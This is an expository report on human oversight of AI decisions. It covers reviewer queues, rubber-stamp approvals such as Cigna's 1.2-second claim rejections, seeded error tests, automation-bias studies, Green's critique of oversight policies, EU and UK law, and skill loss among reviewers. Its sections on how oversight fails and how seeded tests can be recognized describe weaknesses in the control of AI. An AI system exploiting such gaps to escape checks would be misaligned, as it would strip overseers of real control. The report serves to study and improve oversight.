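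Companies have to choose, separately for each kind of case, a safe default for when no reviewer is free. A purchase order can usually wait safely. Waymo's cars also waited where they were until an agent answered, but a stationary car at an intersection can block an ambulance. When a company lets the AI decide because the queue is long, it should record those cases so that people can review a sample later.

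A company can also require a person to take part in every decision above a set level of risk. Wang and Rachev prove that a team can keep up with these cases in the long run only if the average amount of work stays within its capacity; otherwise the company has to hire more people or turn cases away. Waymo turned cases away when it suspended its service.

Cases can wait a long time even when reviewers have enough capacity on average. Suppose reviewers can finish six cases a minute, and compulsory cases arrive at four a minute in normal periods and nine a minute during drift. If drift occurs a fifth of the time, the average is five a minute. A five-minute episode of drift leaves a backlog of about 15 cases. A five-hour episode leaves 900, and the last of them waits two and a half hours, even if the long-run average is the same.

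Sometimes the AI can reduce the load by continuing to work while it waits. Wang, Liu and Wang model several agents that send questions to one person. After asking a question, an agent can work on other parts of its task, keep searching for the answer, and withdraw the question if it finds one. Which question the person should answer first depends on everything else in the queue, so ranking each question by itself isn't enough. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. In 864 synthetic cases, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules. The method suits office work better than live calls, where the customer is waiting too.

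### Boundaries set by the clock

A service can plan for predictable changes in workload by setting the handoff boundary according to the time of day. Companies often give AI the night shift because few people are on duty, but the shortage of staff also makes handoffs harder to answer. Small teams are particularly vulnerable to chance variation in workload. One on-call worker who gets five ten-minute calls an hour is as busy as each member of a team of 20 that gets 100 such calls, but by the same queueing formula, callers wait an average of 50 minutes for the lone worker and one minute for the team.

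At night, a handoff may reach staff within seconds or wait until morning. The British repairs line described earlier forwards its reports to an on-call team within seconds. Klaviyo's *How to configure escalation rules*, the documentation for a customer service agent, says that the business configures what happens at handoff, such as creating a helpdesk ticket or forwarding an email. If nobody reads the ticket or email until morning, the handoff only leaves a message. At five tickets an hour, an eight-hour night would leave 40 for the day team, which in the example above would need two hours of its spare capacity to clear them.

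The AI may also get the conversation back when no person is available. *Salesforce AI escalation*, a guide from the software vendor eesel AI, says this happens with Salesforce's customer service agent. The customer is then talking to the system that just tried to hand the case over. A change of address can wait until morning with little harm, but for a stolen card the service needs someone on call or a safe automatic action, such as freezing the card.

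Taco Bell's idea of using staff at busy times would also set the boundary largely by time of day. *Taco Bell is having second thoughts about relying on AI* reports that Dane Mathews, the chain's chief digital and technology officer, told The Wall Street Journal in an August 2025 interview that it might make sense for a person to take orders at busy restaurants with long lines. He said the company would coach restaurants on when to use the AI and when to "really monitor voice AI and jump in as necessary." eWeek's *Taco Bell Scales Back AI Plans as Drive-Through Tech Faces Problems* reports that the system had struggled especially at peak hours.

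Staff at some pilot restaurants, however, thought voice AI could ease staffing problems, especially on busy or late-night shifts, according to an account from DDO Foods. Both views are reasonable. During a rush, a working AI frees an employee when the kitchen most needs one, but a misunderstood order also holds up more cars. Close monitoring is the hardest option to staff because a crew has the least attention to spare during a rush.

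Blackouts and billing faults are also unpredictable, so a service that schedules its handoffs by time of day still needs a way to call in more people. Those people need recent practice (discussed in the section on skill).

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

A company that underestimates its need for people may cut the staff it depends on in a surge. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) quotes the bank as saying it was "automating simple queries." According to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

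The Finance Sector Union disputed this. In *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, it said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union accused the bank of refusing to be open about call volumes and took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

In August, the bank reversed the decision and apologized. It said in a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* that its initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles "were not redundant." The union said management had admitted to not properly considering that the increase in calls would continue for months. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reported that the 45 employees could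 keep their roles, seek other jobs at the bank or leave.

The bot may really have taken 2,000 calls a week, but people would still have had more calls to answer if other demand rose by more than that. Even if demand had stayed flat, the figure would be weak support for cutting 45 jobs. At ten minutes each, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, or roughly nine people's working week. To fill 45 full-time jobs, each call would have had to take about 51 minutes, and simple queries are usually shorter than average. The bank may have had other reasons for the cuts, but a company can't reliably estimate how many staff it needs from a fall in calls unless it also knows how long those calls took.

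According to the union, the bank was already relying on overtime and team leaders while it planned the cuts. A call center would normally keep both in reserve for a surge.

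## Telling real review from rubber-stamping

A short-staffed team can clear its queue by approving whatever the AI proposes. Its records will then show that a person decided every handed-over case, just as if the team had examined each one.

### What the review could have changed

Whether an approval is a rubber stamp depends on what would have happened if the AI had been wrong. Suppose two analysts at a fraud desk each approve the same legitimate payment, which the AI has marked as safe. One phones the customer first, and the other approves it without checking. Both approvals are correct and look the same in the log. But if the payment had been fraudulent, the first analyst would probably have found out, and the second would have approved it anyway.

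Frequent agreement with the AI doesn't by itself show rubber-stamping. If the AI is right in 98% of cases, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 98% of the time. Effort doesn't show that a review is real either, because an analyst who spends five minutes rereading the AI's summary still can't see what the summary left out. And an analyst who finds an error can't change the result without the authority to block the payment.

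Sometimes a reviewer has a good reason not to check. Reviewing a payment with a 1% chance of error, for example, costs the fraud desk more than it saves. But the desk should put such payments in the automated band and audit a random sample of them. Having an analyst approve them unread costs wages and creates a record of reviews that never took place.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight." It proposes that organizations test whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from their employer to judge independently, instead of treating a reviewer's presence as evidence of control.

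### Why override rates mislead

The easiest thing to measure is how often reviewers override the AI. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 yes/no decisions, 200 of them wrong, and a reviewer sees every decision. The table compares three reviewers.

| | Careful | Random | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| AI errors caught | 180 | about 4 | 0 |
| Correct decisions overturned | 20 | about 196 | 0 |
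| Detection rate | 90% | 2% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.2% | 2% | 0% |
| Errors at the end | 40 | about 392 | 200 |

The careful and random reviewers both override 2% of decisions, but the careful reviewer removes four-fifths of the errors, while the random reviewer nearly doubles them and so does worse than someone who approved everything.

The false-alarm rate is the share of the AI's correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. For the random reviewer, it equals the detection rate because the overrides are unrelated to the AI's errors. A useful reviewer will have a detection rate well above the false-alarm rate.

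A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for a decline in disagreement, which could mean that reviewers are deferring to the AI. But like falling intervention rates at drive-thrus, it could also mean that the AI has improved.

### Seeded tests

A company can't calculate a detection rate from ordinary work, because it doesn't know which of the approved cases were errors. Seeded tests solve this problem because the company plants the errors itself. Airport security has long used a version in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in the output of AI agents and giving a reviewer who misses them a break, a different task or more training.

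A test with seeded errors also needs cases the AI got right, or a reviewer who overrode everything would get a perfect score. Getting a useful estimate takes time. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 seeded errors, the detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. At two seeded errors a day, those 50 take five working weeks.

The seeded errors also have to resemble the real ones. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. The workers caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for which figures counted. A manager who seeded only wrong digits would measure a detection rate of 82%. If half of the real errors were wrong digits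 and half were about the rules, the true rate would be about 57%.

Reviewers can also learn to recognize the tests. A seeded payment might come from a customer with no account history, or a colleague might have seen the same payment last month. Suppose a reviewer recognizes 60 of 100 seeded errors as tests and catches them all, but catches only 12 of the other 40. The measured detection rate will be 72%, although the reviewer misses 70% of the errors that look like ordinary work.

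A company can make tests harder to recognize by building them from real past errors and using each one once. If it does reuse tests, it can compare scores on new and reused ones, since a large gap would suggest that reviewers remember the old ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the AI. This takes a second person's time, but it finds real errors, which the first reviewer could not have recognized as tests.

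People miss errors more often when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so adding many seeded errors can itself make reviewers more alert. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that a measure can lose its value once people work to improve it. For example, a reviewer whose bonus depends on catching seeded errors has a reason to look for those rather than real ones.

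### Time per decision

The time a reviewer spends can rule out a real check but can't prove one happened. The first step is to work out how long a real check takes. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts that reported financial figures for three companies. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and under its instructions each lookup counted as three minutes. The reviewer caught none of the defective drafts with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all with nine.

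These percentages come from an AI reviewer tested on 25 defective drafts for each number of lookups, so people's results could differ. Time limits people too, though. A full check takes 27 minutes, so a person who approves such a draft after three minutes has had time to look up only one line. The experiment counted each missed error as ten hours lost, which makes the full check worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts are defective (27 minutes divided by 600). Below that rate, a quick approval may be the right economic choice even though it isn't a full review.

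A reviewer can spend a long time on a case and still miss its errors. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers spent an average of 55 seconds both on items they judged correctly and on items they got wrong. Many who missed the rule errors had evidently looked at the table without understanding what was wrong with it. A reviewer can also leave a case open while doing something else. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest looking for patterns, such as review times that fall while approvals stay steady, or that don't rise when cases get more complex.

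The best-known case of reviews too short to be real is from the American health insurer Cigna. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's software compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and procedures the company would pay for, and sent mismatches to company doctors, who could reject them in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

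At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 claims. They could have reached that average by reading one claim in 100 for two minutes and signing the rest unread. 1.2 seconds is too short to open a patient's file, let alone judge whether a test was medically necessary.

Cigna replied that the software helps pay doctors faster by checking whether they have submitted the right codes for common, low-cost procedures. The company also said that the review takes place after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care, that doctors can resubmit a claim or appeal, and that the software is not AI. If the decision only requires matching codes, software can make it alone, and Cigna could have presented the rejections as automated. In its reply, Cigna didn't explain what a doctor's signature added. Even though the treatment is over, a patient whose claim fails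 may have to pay the bill.

### A judgment recorded first

Another method is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because it prevents anchoring and leaves a record for later analysis. Suppose reviewers disagree with the AI on 12% of a random sample of cases when they can't see its answer, and on 3% of a similar sample when they can. Seeing the answer has removed three-quarters of their disagreement. Whether that is a loss depends on who was right, so the company still needs the correct answers for at least some of the cases.

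The main drawback of having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer is the cost, because they have to do the whole task. Most companies could afford it only for a sample. It is cheaper where a confidence boundary already limits the queue to doubtful cases, and the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy when reviewers of such cases didn't see the AI's rating. A hurried reviewer can also defeat the method by entering a guess and then switching to the AI's answer. The method suits a yes/no decision much better than a ten-page draft, which a reviewer can't judge without reading.

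### The evidence on automation bias

In one of the founding experiments on automation bias, from 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some students also had a computer that alerted them to events. The gauges were always right, and the computer usually was. When the computer failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for students who had only the gauges. When it recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. Researchers call missing an unannounced event an error of omission, and following a wrong recommendation an error of commission.

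In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on automation bias. They concluded that it affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. They attributed it mainly to attention, because people with several tasks look less at whatever the machine seems to be handling.

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

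| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares good advice with bad advice and has no baseline without advice, so part of each gap could come from good suggestions raising the first figure. According to the review, the AI was also simulated, so the study shows how radiologists respond to what they believe is an AI's advice, not how they work with a real product. Even so, very experienced readers gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

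AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was none. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. At least some of them had looked less carefully, rather than seeing a tumor and then deferring to the AI, as Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation would predict.

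Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested false alarms. Without AI, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as normal. When the AI marked a harmless feature on those scans as an aneurysm, they rated only 7 as normal. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as normal with and without the AI. The whole study had only nine readers, so the result may reflect a few individuals.

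*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wanted to. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

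The doctors who received bad advice on three cases put the right diagnosis first 76.1% of the time overall, against 90.5% in the other group. That average includes three cases where their advice was sound. If the two groups did equally well on those, the doctors who received bad advice were right about 62% of the time on the cases with errors, which means the errors lowered their accuracy substantially but they still got most of those diagnoses right.

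Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, then tested a remedy on 72 doctors. Each doctor received six recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of them contained errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light may have made the doctors think harder about the doubtful cases, or they may simply have followed the other three models. In the second case, they would be no better protected against an error that all the models share.

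Some studies found much less deference to wrong recommendations. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of the cases the researchers counted, and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9%. Committing to an answer first may have helped, but comparing the two groups doesn't test that because both did so.

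Whether a study finds automation bias also seems to depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four that did not used experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that found bias in such experts found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the others paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. The mammogram results show that experts can have the bias too, but a figure from online workers is a poor guide to how a fraud analyst with ten years' experience will perform.

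Attitudes and workload also affect the result. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, while a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference. Some workers also had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer wrong figures, as we would expect if they were avoiding the extra work. But their overall accuracy was no worse, because they also rejected fewer correct figures, which a manager who looked only at the detection rate would have missed.

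### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, draws a radical conclusion from this kind of evidence. He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use, for example in courts and welfare offices.

1. These policies rely on people to protect the public from an algorithm's errors and biases.
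2. That protection works only if people can tell when the algorithm is wrong and correct it.
3. The research shows that people can't do this reliably. They accept bad advice, and when they do override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.
4. The policies therefore don't provide the protection they promise.
5. The promise still has an effect, because a human reviewer makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use.
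6. When the algorithm causes harm, its vendor and the agency that bought it can blame the reviewer, who had little power to prevent it.

The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit illustrates the last step. Facial recognition software had matched Williams to a shoplifter, and the police chief later blamed sloppy work by investigators. The investigators had made serious mistakes, but by focusing on those mistakes the department drew attention away from its decision to use the software.

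Green doesn't propose removing human reviewers, but he wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the plan and approve or reject it. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him making a similar point about a commercial service. He says the people who review Google's bans of Gmail accounts are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through.

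The third premise is the most open to challenge, because some reviewers do well. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether a creditor's court filing meets the legal requirements for winning a case the debtor hasn't contested. The assistant cited the passages behind its answers. Reviewers who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took over 25% less time. On one requirement, the balance of the debt when the creditor wrote it off, they made 62% fewer errors.

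The citations probably helped because a reviewer could compare the AI's answer with the document in seconds. They would help less if reviewers took a citation as proof without checking it, a shortcut that Mitchell and colleagues report from other research.

A second example is *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomized trial in which general cardiologists worked with an AI called AMIE. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, or made-up details, in 6.5% of its responses, and the researchers say they identified most of them. This is limited evidence of real review, because the cardiologists couldn't report hallucinations they didn't notice. The assessments they produced with the AI also contained fewer errors overall, which is stronger evidence.

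Neither study involved a long queue of routine approvals, which is the situation that worries Green most. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. That weakens the evidence both for and against Green's third premise. A more defensible version would be that nobody should assume people can catch an algorithm's errors until somebody has measured how well they do so in the actual job. The rest of the argument still works with that weaker premise, because an untested reviewer can lend credibility to a bad system just as well as an incompetent one can. Green's demand for evidence before deployment also follows from it.

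### Can better jobs and interfaces answer Green?

Researchers who design oversight work reply that people often fail at oversight because the job is badly designed. In the earlier workshops on AI grading, Faas and colleagues found that reviewers wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a way to contribute meaningfully, and contact with other reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it.

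In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (October 2026), Faas, Dargasz and colleagues tried some of these ideas in a real job. For three months they followed eight tutors on a university statistics course, where 159 students used an AI learning assistant. Each tutor read at least five of the students' conversations a week and commented on how the AI had behaved.

The tutors found the workload manageable but the work repetitive, and they couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. In week nine, the researchers introduced a new interface that let the tutors choose which conversations to read, share them with colleagues, send messages to students and receive feedback on their own comments. They also changed the AI's instructions once, based on what the tutors had written.

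The tutors liked choosing conversations and sharing them, and most reported feeling more competent. But they still found the work repetitive and doubted that it mattered. The researchers conclude that an interface can't give reviewers a sense of impact unless their corrections regularly change the system.

The tutors also lacked an agreed standard. One realized he had marked a behavior as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. The researchers argue that the people in charge of the course have to decide how the assistant should behave, because interface design can't settle that question. Until they do, nobody can run a seeded test either, because there is no correct answer to compare the reviewer's with.

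The study is only a partial answer to Green. It had eight participants and measured their experience of the work, not how many errors they caught. A reviewer who finds the job more interesting will probably look harder, but a company would have to test that by comparing detection rates before and after the change.

### What the law requires of a reviewer with a queue

Under European and British law, there are consequences that depend on whether human review is real. To compare the rules, suppose a loan officer has an eight-hour day to confirm 240 refusals recommended by an AI. That allows two minutes for each, but reading an application and its documents takes six, so the officer can properly check only 80 of them.

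Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a loan is one such decision. European regulators' guidance says that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture." The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

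By that standard, at least 160 of the 240 refusals are probably automated, even if an officer signs them. They may still be legal, for instance if automation is necessary for the contract or the applicant has explicitly agreed to it. But the lender must then let applicants put their case to a person and contest the result. The officer could spend the time on applicants who object, provided the lender told everyone that the first decision was automated.

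The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks used to decide whether to lend. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. So a lender can't avoid Article 22 just by placing an employee between the score and the refusal.

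The ruling makes it important for the loan officer to have grounds for a decision other than the score. Agreeing with the score almost every time will look bad, even though a reviewer who checks everything will do the same if the score is very accurate. The lender would be in a better position if it could show what the officer examined and how often they caught seeded errors.

Britain rewrote its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to predict things about someone. If a reviewer signs off after two minutes on a file that takes six minutes to review, their involvement would be hard to defend as meaningful.

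Failing the test has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. Except where they use sensitive data such as health records, British lenders can generally automate such decisions if they tell applicants about them, let applicants respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. They therefore have less reason to pretend that the officer reviews everything.

The EU's AI Act regulates the reviewer's working conditions more directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or sorts emergency calls, but not AI that detects financial fraud. The Act would therefore cover the loan officer but probably not the fraud desk. Article 14 requires the system's supplier to design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organization that uses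 the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties do not apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on July 27, 2026. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the regulation moved the start date for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

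Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a minimum detection rate. But a lender that gives its officer two minutes for a six-minute check would struggle to show that it provides the necessary support, however well trained the officer is. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. If Parasuraman and Manzey were right that instructions don't prevent automation bias, a warning on the officer's screen will do little unless the officer also has the full six minutes for the check.

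## Whether people keep the skill to take over

Having six minutes per file won't help a loan officer who can no longer judge an application without the AI, or a new officer who has never judged one alone. How fast people lose this skill and whether newcomers acquire it depend partly on which cases the handoff boundary leaves to them.

### How a boundary changes practice

Suppose 100 workers at a call center answer 20,000 calls a week. Of these, 14,000 are easy and take five minutes each, and 6,000 are hard and take 15. Each worker gets about 140 easy calls and 60 hard ones. An AI then takes over 12,000 of the easy calls, and the center cuts its staff to 60.

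The remaining workers spend about as long on the phone as before, but each now gets 33 easy calls and 100 hard ones. They get less practice with easy calls and two-thirds more with hard ones, so they may well become better at the calls the AI can't handle.

That changes if the AI improves and takes 5,000 of the hard calls too. Sixteen workers could then answer the rest. If the center keeps only those 16, they stay in practice but are too few to cover an outage. If it keeps all 60 in case the AI fails, each gets about 17 hard calls a week, less than a third of the original number.

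Newcomers are affected from the start because they have fewer easy calls to learn from. Before the AI was introduced, there were enough easy calls to keep about 44 people busy full time, so a trainee could spend months on them before taking a hard one. The 2,000 easy calls that remain would occupy about six people.

Customer service research has measured how people work with an AI more than what they could do without it. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which AI assistance made customer support agents more productive, especially the less experienced ones, while the quality of the most skilled agents' work fell slightly. The Taobao experiment covered only about two weeks with the AI and did not test workers' unaided skill. In content moderation, Hu and the researchers at Zefr tested the accuracy of AI models, not of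 moderators. None of this work can confirm or rule out any of the three effects in the example (less practice overall, fewer easy cases for novices, and more hard cases for those who remain).

Some evidence about novices comes from other fields. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library gained little speed and ended up worse at reading and debugging code unaided. In a study by Bastani and coauthors, high school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more practice problems, but after losing access to it they scored below classmates who had never had it. The learners in both studies at least worked on the problems, whereas a trainee who receives only the cases the AI hands off never sees the ones it finishes. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such people may never build the knowledge they would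 need to intervene.

### The colonoscopy study

The closest measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centers introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it on some dates but not on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared the colonoscopies doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those they performed without it in the three months after.

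Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

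The study has serious weaknesses as evidence of skill loss. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

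Zhou notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the colon, which strongly affects what they find. It is also unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. The two groups of patients differed somewhat, but the later group included more men, in whom doctors found adenomas more often, which should have raised the detection rate. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, a paper on liability for AI-assisted work, adds that the study has a correction that restores a variable missing from its analysis.

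According to The Hospitalist, a medical publication, the researchers said the drop appeared in several centers and among most of the doctors, which makes it less likely that a few individuals caused it. They also said the drop was larger in centers with higher initial detection rates, but chance could produce that pattern, because a center that happens to have an unusually good quarter will probably have a more ordinary one next.

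Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered another interpretation, which they call skill reallocation, in a letter to the journal titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Doctors who trust the AI to spot growths may focus less on scanning and more on exposing every part of the colon. Van de Sande and colleagues argued that this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and his coauthors replied that their own study was "hypothesis-generating" and called for better trials.

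A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases and recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
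| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they showed no sign of having learned from it. The trial can't rule out a moderate loss of skill, since the confidence interval for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

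Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days. If so, the loss may be temporary. But people behind a handoff boundary are like the Polish doctors, because they work with an AI every day and then suddenly have to manage without it. A customer or patient who arrives in the first hour after the handoff gets worse service whether the cause is lost skill or habit. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, since a short warm-up could correct a habit but would not restore a skill.

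A recent review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians only in the Polish study. One study of clinicians is weak evidence for how a fraud desk or a moderation team will perform after five years.

### What pilots forget

Aviation has a longer record with automation. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a 2014 simulator study by Casner and coauthors, in which airline pilots who relied on automation kept their ability to handle the controls better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. Earlier research on skills in general also found that people lose cognitive skills faster than physical ones when they don't use them. Reviewing a payment or a post is almost entirely cognitive work, so analysts and moderators may be more prone to losing their skills than pilots.

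In the other study, from 2016, Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school. The study was observational, so pilots with more recent practice may also have differed in other ways. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that long-serving staff will stay good at work they no longer do.

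### The reliability paradox

Singh and colleagues turn Bainbridge's argument about fading skills into a formula. Their model describes a worker who is less productive than the AI when the AI works, and it has four quantities:

- *h* is the share of the work that the company routes through the worker instead of leaving it to the AI alone.
- *π* is the probability that the AI fails and the worker has to do the task unaided.
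- *φ* is the rate at which the worker learns.
- *γ* is the rate at which skill erodes when the AI does the work.

In each period, learning is proportional to *φπh* and erosion to *γ*(1 − *h*). Skill stays constant when the two are equal, which happens when

*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*).

Suppose *φ* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.02. If the AI fails 20% of the time, the worker has to be involved in 0.02/0.12, or 17%, of the work to keep their skill. If it fails 2% of the time, the share rises to 0.02/0.03, or 67%. As failures become rarer, the share approaches 100%. Singh and colleagues call this the automation paradox, and Bauer calls it the reliability paradox.

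In the model, a company that doesn't have to compete for workers involves them only so that they can take over when the AI fails. The less often the company expects failures, the less skill it wants to maintain. A more reliable AI therefore makes the company willing to pay for less practice, even though people need more.

Competition for workers can help, because people may prefer a job that builds their skills. But it also lets a company hire people its rival has trained. In one of the paper's examples, a company that leaves training to its rival earns 7.73 per worker, while the rival earns 7.47. Competition can also shift a company's attention from its least skilled workers to those almost as good as the AI, which would be bad for novices.

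All of this depends on the assumption that involvement teaches people something only to the extent that the AI fails. Bauer relaxes it by letting people also learn from checking answers that turn out to be correct. If *κ* is how much they learn that way, as a fraction of what a failure teaches them, the formula becomes

*h* = *γ* / (*φ*[*κ* + *π*(1 − *κ*)] + *γ*).

With the same values of *φ* and *γ*, the required share of the work is:

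| Learning from a correct answer (*κ*) | AI fails 20% of the time | AI fails 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 17% | 67% |
| A tenth as much as from a failure (0.1) | 13% | 25% |
| Half as much (0.5) | 6% | 7% |
| Just as much (1) | 4% | 4% |

Even a little learning from correct answers removes most of the problem. In principle the paradox remains for any *κ* below 1, but at *κ* = 0.5 it is too small to matter.

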